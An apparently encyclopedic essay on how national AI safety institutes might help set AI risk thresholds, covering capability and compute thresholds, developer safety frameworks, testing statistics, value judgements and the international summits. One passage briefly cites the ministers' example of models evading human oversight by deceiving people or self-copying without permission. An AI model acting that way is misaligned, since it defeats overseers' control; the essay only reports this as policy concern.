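# Proposed roles of national AI safety institutes in setting risk thresholds

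## What risk thresholds are, and what the national institutes do

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm, above which a company may not develop or release an AI model. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used similar limits for decades. The limits for AI are newer and looser, and they are largely written by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies to test those models. Some proposals would give these bodies a role in deciding how much risk from AI is too much, which depends partly on measurement and partly on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

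### Risk, capability and compute

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a risk threshold has to state both. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they sketch a similar limit, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't give values for X and Y, which are hard to set.

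The simplest risk threshold is a single pair of numbers, one for likelihood and one for severity. If a regulator multiplies the two and caps the product, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths counts the same as the certainty of one death. A regulator who thinks the large disaster is worse can instead set several pairs, with the permitted likelihood falling faster than the death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators who limit fatalities mostly use several pairs.

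A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a halt. Developers put these in their safety frameworks, the published policies that explain which risks they track, at what thresholds they act, and how. OpenAI has one for models that speed up AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) singles it out as unusually precise. A model crosses it if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI commits to halt further development at that point. The threshold doesn't specify how likely or severe any harm would be. The damage such a model would do also depends on factors that a test of the model alone cannot settle, including who gets access to it and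 how well society has prepared.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or rule applies to a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act classes general-purpose models above that threshold as posing "systemic risk" and requires their developers to evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Computation is easy to count, and developers can forecast it before training begins, but it is a crude guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms can all make a model more capable with no increase in computation. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, but they must decide separately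 how much risk to accept from them.

Computation roughly predicts capability, and capability is one contributor to risk. Going from computation to capability to risk, each is closer to what people care about but harder for a laboratory to measure with confidence. Koessler and colleagues propose starting with risk and using it to set capability thresholds. For biological weapons, a regulator or company would first decide what increase in the chance of an attack it will not accept. It would then draw up a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to people being hurt, and use it to find the level of biological skill at which the estimated risk would pass that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and crossing it would trigger safeguards meant to bring the risk back down. Developers could then routinely test for the capability without estimating the risk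 afresh each time.

The weak point is the risk model. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions about models without determining them. The exercise is still worthwhile, because a developer who sets a capability threshold without the earlier steps accepts some level of risk without saying what it is. Outsiders also can't tell whether the developer's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons permit even roughly the same amount of harm. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was.

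### The institutes

National institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The first was the British one, which began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April 2023. The UK government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups these three together and traces their design to the British model.

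*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the UK government's reasons for creating the institute. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required national-security knowledge that only a government holds. And ministers would struggle to write good rules for AI without understanding it better. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

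Ministers were equally explicit that the institute would not be a regulator, would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Having the institute approve models would require the government to reverse these founding terms.

Both institutes have since dropped "Safety" from their names. According to the Longterm Wiki, the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. UK AISI still describes its work in terms of risk. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, it exists to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it develops and tests ways to reduce them. The same page lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, though it was originally part of the Department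 for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of these bodies into research, standards and cooperation, with the testing of models running through all of it.

Research mostly means finding out what models can do. UK AISI's early tests covered whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could act on its own in ways people would struggle to control, and how easily users could get round its safeguards. The institute also works on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

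Standards work means writing guidance that others follow. This guidance ranges from voluntary procedures in the United States and Japan to texts that contribute to regulation in the European Union. One of the American institute's first publications, a July 2024 draft on the misuse of powerful models, included advice to developers on defining risk thresholds.

Cooperation covers agreements with other institutes and with companies, and efforts to build scientific consensus across borders.

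The institutes' work matches the task of setting thresholds less closely than the scheme suggests. UK AISI's founding paper lists testing, foundational research and information exchange as core functions, and mentions standards only as something that government testing should support. The American institute, CAISI, developed within a standards agency, so it is better placed than UK AISI to draft thresholds.

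Araujo and colleagues also note that the UK, US and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers as of October 2024. The EU AI Office, the European Commission office that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is the exception among comparable bodies because it both tests models and regulates them. According to IAPS, part of the appeal of testing is that passing or failing should lead to actions fixed in advance. So far, however, the institutes without regulatory powers have rarely set those actions.

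### Who sets thresholds now

For the most part, developers set the thresholds. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Others, including NVIDIA, joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds.

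Governments get a modest part. Companies should define their thresholds, in the words of the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The text contains no procedure for giving that input and no duty to follow it. A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for most of the largest signatories means the United States. UK AISI can contribute to an American company's thresholds only as one more trusted actor, if the company chooses to ask. A later paragraph has companies explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their frameworks, so a company could keep its word by explaining that they don't. (Governments at the same summit declared an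 intention to identify thresholds of their own, in a separate ministerial statement.)

The commitments also let companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone can assess whether the model has breached them. A developer may therefore set capability thresholds and no risk threshold.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published the most detailed assessment of the companies' frameworks in December 2025. They scored the 12 frameworks then in existence against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. They marked each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment), and gave vague promises ("we may consider") lower marks than firm ones. One researcher gave the first marks in each area, and two others checked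 them for consistency. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The companies scored worse on the criteria for "setting a risk tolerance", the scorers' term for stating the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the rest below 10%.

| What the scorers looked for | Best score | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement, at least in words, of the most risk the company accepts in each area | Meta, 75% | Named catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
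| A limit that combines severity with probability | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | Meta: a stated hope of quantifying risk. OpenAI and Magic: a partly numerical definition of severe harm |
| Outside guidance or public input on where the limit lies | Google DeepMind, 10% | References to "relevant high-quality research" and to information from industry forums |

Some of the frameworks contain figures for how severe a harm would be. xAI's refers to more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk threshold also needs a probability, and neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept.

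A numerical threshold also helps little if nothing connects it to harm. The winter 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, describes two more of xAI's thresholds. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the test questions could check these. But xAI doesn't tie them to a particular route to disaster or a particular safeguard, so it is hard to see why the limit on restricted questions is one in 20 rather than one in 200.

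In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Instead, it kept a list of specific worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This let an institute see what threshold a developer was using, but did not give it a role in setting that threshold. The framework also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, which makes the accepted level of risk depend on the least careful competitor.

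The scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. They scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company with sound private limits but a thin public document would do badly. They did not judge whether thresholds were set at the right level. SaferAI had also helped write one of the 12 frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. The low scores for outside input are harder to excuse, because the Seoul text calls for companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds and to take input from trusted actors, and the frameworks contain almost nothing on either.

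More recent scoring suggests some change since then. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts gave each of nine companies a single grade for its whole safety framework, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud | D- |
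| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

These letter grades cannot be converted into SaferAI's percentages, because the panel weighed the evidence at its own discretion rather than using 65 fixed criteria. The complaint about thresholds has barely changed, though. The leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides. The index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. Z.ai and Mistral, both signatories at Seoul, still had no full framework two years later.

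Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, in some cases by making the pause conditional on what competitors do. A promise to stop was the strongest part of what companies agreed to in Seoul. A threshold that no longer obliges the company to act mainly describes a level of risk.

Most proposals to involve the national institutes start from this gap, but they differ in how much power they would give an institute. It could advise a government or developer on the point at which a capability looks dangerous, and leave the decision to them. It could draft the threshold, or the technical standard that contains it, for a legislature or regulator to adopt. Or it could certify that a particular model or developer stays within a threshold, as a condition of permission to release. All three roles raise questions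 of mandate, independence and legitimacy. The British institute's founders ruled out regulation, and the American institute began without regulatory powers. An institute also belongs to a government with its own hopes for the AI industry, and needs the cooperation of the developers whose models it tests. Finally, the Y in a risk threshold is a claim about how much danger the public should bear, and skill at testing models does not obviously entitle anyone to make that claim on the public's behalf.

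## Which steps in setting a threshold are technical and which are value judgements

To set a risk threshold, a government would have to choose a harm and how severe it must be to count, choose how often to tolerate it, and divide that allowance among developers. It would then have to model how an AI system adds to the risk, derive a capability threshold, test models against it, and decide how to respond to the results. Specialists usually divide such work into risk assessment (estimating how large a risk is) and risk management (deciding what to do about it, including whether to accept it). The later steps involve choices as well as measurement, so leaving the early steps to ministers and the later ones to the national institutes would not limit the institutes to measuring, the role that would suit them.

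It also helps to distinguish value judgements from factual questions with poor data. Experts can only guess how many groups will try to make a biological weapon next year, but this is a factual question, and better intelligence would make their guesses more accurate. Whether one successful attack in ten thousand years is too many is a value judgement, so better intelligence would not settle it.

### Choosing the harm, the limit and the shares

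A risk threshold covers a particular type of risk, and someone has to decide what that type includes. Koessler and colleagues list several decisions to make before setting a limit. Deaths are easier to count than discrimination or social disruption, so a regulator may want to begin with deaths, though they warn against neglecting the other harms for that reason. A limit on harm within twelve months would suit the business year, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the attack might fall outside that period. A rule that counts only direct effects would include the victims of a criminal who used the model but exclude workers who lose their jobs to it. A limit on deaths from biological attacks should be stricter than a limit on all deaths from AI, because it covers only part of the total.

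Severity needs a number as well. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, doesn't specify how many thousands. They also found no explicit link between this definition and OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI could choose a number quickly, but linking it to the capability thresholds would take research into how a given capability leads to deaths.

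According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have had three main ways of choosing how often to tolerate a harm. They can look at the risks people already run, for instance by driving, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. All three methods require value judgements as well as facts. Road statistics can be used to measure the risk drivers run, but whether strangers should bear the same risk from a model they have never used is a value judgement. A cost-benefit analysis needs a value for a human life and a forecast of what AI will be good for. Maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate benefits, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues still think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may have no parallel in other industries.

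A government that would rather copy an existing limit can choose from published ones. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 report for IAPS by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, draws on a 2016 survey of the limits that governments and industry bodies place on accidents with many victims. For events that kill 1,000 people or more, the maximum probability ranges from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the looser limit in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold. The stricter one is a Czech limit for hazardous facilities, and it may be unrealistic for many of them. Regulators often set a second limit about a hundred times lower, below which they call a risk "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues cite another survey with a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, but those figures are for this lower limit, so the two surveys conflict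 less than they appear to.

The limits in the IAPS range differ by a factor of a million. Some of that spread may come from differences between the activities they cover, but measurements of tunnels or chemical plants can't determine which limit is right for AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers put the threshold for their most dangerous class of model somewhere in the range, until a government or industry body standardises one. They apply this threshold to a model's risk before safeguards, so crossing it triggers protective measures. The same number applied to the risk that remains after safeguards would be a different rule.

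Most of these harms could also happen without AI, so a threshold will usually cover the increase that AI causes, measured against a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The last two baselines can rise as new models are released. If each new model may add 5% to the risk from the one before, the risk can double within fifteen releases without any of them exceeding the limit.

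Limits set relative to a baseline can permit a lot of risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy tentatively placed one threshold at the point where AI becomes the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues interpret this as allowing AI to add as much risk as already exists. They cite an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing over 1,000 people is above 1% a year, which is a hundred times the loosest limit in their range. If other advances in biotechnology raised that chance to 10%, the permitted risk from AI would rise with it. They therefore recommend absolute limits. The case for relative limits, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to quantify the absolute risk well, while comparisons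 between models can still be meaningful. That seems a good reason to compare models when testing them, but a weak reason to base the limit itself on comparisons, since comparing two models cannot show that either is safe enough.

The allowance also has to cover more than one company. The Czech limit is for hazardous facilities, and a regulator who applied a similar limit to each developer separately would let the total risk grow with every new company. If the regulator fixes the total instead, someone has to divide it among developers. Equal shares favour small developers, while shares based on the number of users favour large ones. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division inside a single company. It treats the limit as a "budget", and a developer that wants better coding models might allocate more of it to the risk of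 cyberattacks. It says experts should guide the split, but the considerations it lists include the expected benefits of each capability and the company's strategic priorities. Dividing the budget across a whole industry would look more like economic policy than risk assessment.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Once a limit and a share are set, most of the remaining work is estimation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building a risk model and applies them to AI-enabled cyberattacks. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the method, analysts pick representative scenarios, break each one into a sequence of events, and estimate baseline figures for what would happen without AI. They then use benchmarks and other indicators to estimate how much an AI system changes those figures, and combine the results into an overall estimate of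 risk.

Where data are missing, experts have to make estimates. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the others' views. Such a survey could identify the hacking tasks a model would have to master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. Unlike most benchmark scores, scores on a test made up of those tasks would correspond to a real-world risk.

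Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack, how skilled those attackers are, and where society is vulnerable. A national institute with access to both kinds of knowledge would be better placed than either a developer or an ordinary regulator to fill in a risk model.

Analysts still have to choose which routes to disaster to model, and leaving one out in effect gives it a probability of zero. Ziosi and colleagues add that numbers can create a false sense of precision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) examines a partial remedy, Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain events by probabilities so that new evidence about one event changes the estimates for the others. A critic can see which assumption produced the result and dispute it.

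In Koessler and colleagues' scheme, once the risk model is finished, risk thresholds help set capability thresholds, and developers base most training and release decisions on those. A developer can also use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a particular model and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. Most other industries work this way. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would keep the direct comparison as a backstop, in case the capability thresholds miss something or go out of date. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, its developer might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

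Using risk thresholds only to "inform" capability thresholds leaves companies with discretion. Koessler and colleagues allow that a company might find that one of its capability thresholds lets too much risk through and still keep it, either because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits. The first reason is a technical judgement, but the second is a value judgement that reopens a question the risk threshold was supposed to settle. One of their main arguments for risk thresholds is that a limit fixed in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and each exception weakens that argument. They acknowledge that a strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A regulator could respond by making its own estimates or by requiring outside assessors.

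Campos and colleagues leave less room for judgement by turning a risk threshold into pairs of measurable targets. A key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for protection, such as how well a company guards its model against theft or how often users get round its safeguards. Once any two of the risk threshold, the level of danger and the level of protection are set, the risk model gives the third. For example, the threshold and a level of danger together determine the minimum level of protection.

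One fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, its developer must reach level 3 on a published security scale to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The 1% and the $500 million are choices. The link between a 60% score, level 3 security and that amount of damage is a factual claim, which could be wrong. If a government preferred 0.1%, the developer would need either better security or a lower score at which the requirement starts. A developer that could not reach the required protection would have to stop development until it could.

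Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish with current methods. Both schemes face this problem, and they differ mainly in what a developer should do while the estimates are bad. Campos and colleagues would hold the developer to the rule, while Koessler and colleagues would allow it discretion. Choosing between these responses depends both on the quality of the data and on whether one is more worried about holding back a safe model or releasing a dangerous one.

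### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to limit AI-assisted biological attacks that kill 1,000 people or more. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the yearly limits, which are the two ends of the range that Anderson-Samways and colleagues report.

If the looser limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to the extra risk from all AI models together, ten developers with equal shares get 1 in 100,000 each. This example assumes that someone attempts such an attack once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that AI does not change how often people try. Each developer may then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by its share of the risk divided by the number of attempts a year: 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

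Suppose an institute tests a model by having 60 volunteers work through a harmless imitation of the whole task with the model's help, and all 60 fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 60 failures, the institute can therefore be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 5%. The permitted rate is a thousand times smaller, so the institute would need about 60,000 trials without a success to show that the model meets it.

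| Input or result | Looser limit | Stricter limit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks killing 1,000 or more, per year, from all AI models | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Chosen |
| Share of each of ten developers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | Chosen |
| Attempted attacks per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | Estimated |
| Permitted added chance of success per attempt | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100 billion | Calculated |
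| Trials needed, all without success | 60,000 | 60 billion | Calculated, at a chosen confidence level |

At the stricter end, the institute would need about seven trials for every person alive. Even 60,000 trials would be infeasible for the kind of study that matters most because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, realistic tests with qualified participants are slow and expensive.

The rule of three also assumes that nobody would succeed without the model, which makes the problem look easier than it is. A baseline risk of 1% a year, with 0.2 attempts a year, implies that about 5% of attempts would succeed without AI. The permitted increase would raise the success rate from 5% to 5.005%. A conventional trial (5% significance level, 80% power) would need about 300 million participants in each of two groups, one with the model and one without, to detect a difference that small.

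The assumption that AI does not change the number of attempts also matters. At a 5% success rate, one extra attempt per century would add 5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, five times the looser limit for the whole industry. Testing a model would not reveal this added risk, because it depends on how many people try because of the model.

A risk model can make testing manageable by breaking the task into stages. Koessler and colleagues mention one division of a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. In the simpler case, where nobody succeeds without the model, an attacker who must pass all five stages with a 14% chance at each has an overall chance of about 5 in 100,000. The capability threshold could then be that novices using the model pass no stage more than 14% of the time. Sixty trials at each stage are enough to tell a 14% pass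 rate from, say, 40%. Under the stricter limit, the permitted rate is about 0.9% per stage, and testing for it would take some 340 straight failures at each stage, which is a lot of work but conceivable.

This threshold rests on the assumption that passing one stage makes a person no more likely to pass the next. That assumption is probably false, because someone with the skill and patience for one stage is more likely to manage the others. In the extreme case, the same 14% of people pass every stage, and the overall success rate is also 14%, nearly 3,000 times the permitted rate. Dividing the task into stages avoids an impossible experiment but requires a judgement about how strongly the skills are correlated. That judgement is technical, and an institute could test it by having the same volunteers attempt several stages.

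An institute could also measure the pass rates, test how easily users get round a developer's safeguards, and work with intelligence agencies to estimate the number of attempts. Testing could not determine the yearly limit, the developers' shares or the confidence level. These choices can affect the permitted rate per attempt more than large errors in the estimates do. A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts changes the permitted rate by a factor of ten, while moving from one end of the published range of limits to the other changes it by a factor of a million.

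### How much evidence is enough

The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is a convention. At 90% confidence the institute could stop after about 46,000 trials, and at 99% it would need about 92,000. How certain the institute should be is a value judgement that it can't settle by running more trials.

The institute might wrongly flag a harmless model as dangerous, which costs the developer money and deprives the public of any benefits from the model, or it might clear a dangerous one. With a fixed number of trials, reducing the chance of one error raises the chance of the other. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between the two as one of three value judgements in setting a risk threshold, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. They think the margin of safety should be larger where the harm is worse and harder to reverse.

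Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that, because of this risk, scientists make value judgements as part of their work, whether or not they notice. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. On this view, an institute that announces that a model is below a capability threshold has already decided how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

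Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. She recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had tried to justify theories by reason and evidence alone, but could not keep values out entirely. She extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample. Testers of AI models make many such choices, including how hard to push a model to show what it can do, how skilled the volunteers should be, and whether an attempt that nearly worked counts as a success. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluations may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than real users will have, and so make it look safer than it is. Campos and colleagues want testers to work at least as hard as a potential attacker would, and to aim for an upper bound on what the model can do. This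 cautious policy will sometimes produce false alarms.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide how to act. The same finding bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. For an institute, this would mean publishing the number of trials, the number of successes and the range of success rates consistent with them, without announcing that a model has passed. A company deciding whether to let its own staff use a model could then apply a different standard to the same results than a minister deciding whether to allow public use. UK AISI's founding promise not to designate any system as "safe" is consistent with this approach.

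Leaving acceptance to someone else also makes sense because the final decision involves several kinds of harm, and knowing how to test for a harm doesn't include knowing how to weigh it against others. A model might be well within the limit for cyberattacks and slightly over the one for biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues list it as an open problem whether one excessive risk should rule out the whole model, and how to add up harms as different as deaths, financial losses and discrimination.

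Rudner had anticipated something like Jeffrey's reply. He argued that to report that a hypothesis is 95% probable, a scientist must accept that 95% is the right figure, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends a version of his conclusion for people who advise governments. Advisers must put their findings into a form policymakers can use, and Steele argues that, for practical reasons, they cannot do this without value judgements.

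The 60 failed trials show how much can depend on the form of a report. An analyst who first assumed that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely would now put the chance that the true rate is below 5 in 100,000 at about 0.3%. An analyst who first assumed that the rate was equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 1 in 10 billion up to certainty, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, would put that chance at roughly 70%. Both calculations are correct. An institute could publish both figures, in the spirit of Jeffrey's reply, but a minister given a range of 0.3% to 70% will ask which figure to use.

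With enough experience of similar models, an institute could choose between these starting points on the evidence, without making an ethical decision. With as little evidence as this, it could defend either, and an adviser who picks the more pessimistic figure because the harm would be so terrible is making the kind of value judgement Rudner described. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works best where the data are good, as they might be for the pass rate at a single stage of the task, and worst for the rare catastrophes that AI risk thresholds mostly address.

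A government could narrow the testers' discretion by settling some of these matters before testing starts, such as the confidence level, the kind of attacker that the volunteers should imitate, and the size of the safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires such a margin, to allow for tests that underestimate a model, later gains in capability, and safeguards that users get round. They find that developers often leave it out. Even with these instructions, testers would still have to make some judgements, such as whether to count a stage that a volunteer had mostly completed when time ran out.

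## Institutes as advisers on thresholds

The weakest role proposed for a national institute is adviser. The institute supplies evidence about a model or recommends a limit, and a minister, regulator or developer decides. The role fits bodies that governments set up to test models, because an adviser needs no power to block a release. The advice makes a difference only if someone wants it, and the record since 2024 is discouraging on that point.

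### From Seoul to Delhi

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe without safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement.

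The ministers gave two examples of such capabilities. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers didn't specify how much help or evasion would count as severe.

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments a day earlier had promised to set thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable", while the ministers wrote "severe". Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, explained in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. The ministers counted a risk as severe if it would be severe without safeguards.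 A government could therefore identify every severe risk without taking a position on how much risk should remain once safeguards are in place, a decision that Donelan's division left to the companies.

The press release also overstated the ministers' commitment. It announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", but in their statement the ministers only planned to identify thresholds together and hoped to have proposals ready. They made no particular body responsible for writing those proposals. They mentioned the institutes only in connection with sharing good practice and test data and working together on guidelines for safety testing.

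Some observers expected the Paris summit to take the work further. A month beforehand, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed continued progress on safety commitments as one of three conditions for success. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

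*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, accuses the organisers of entirely ignoring the promises on thresholds made in Seoul. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks in time for Paris. Transformer's accusation is slightly unfair, since UK AISI and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds at the summit, although a workshop of experts could not deliver what the ministers had promised.

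A year later, thresholds were even lower on the agenda. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration in February 2026, this time with American and Chinese support. Leading developers also voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. According to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), these commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed the risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these concerns never reached the official outcome.

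An international threshold looks unlikely, for reasons that better advice would not change. Michael Kratsios, who represented the White House in Delhi, said there that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Perrigo that other countries have little leverage because frontier models come almost entirely from the United States, with a few from China. A government could still ask its own institute for advice on a national threshold.

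### What the institutes' network says about thresholds

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its *Mission statement* (2024), the members called themselves "technical organisations" that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions, which is close to an advisory role.

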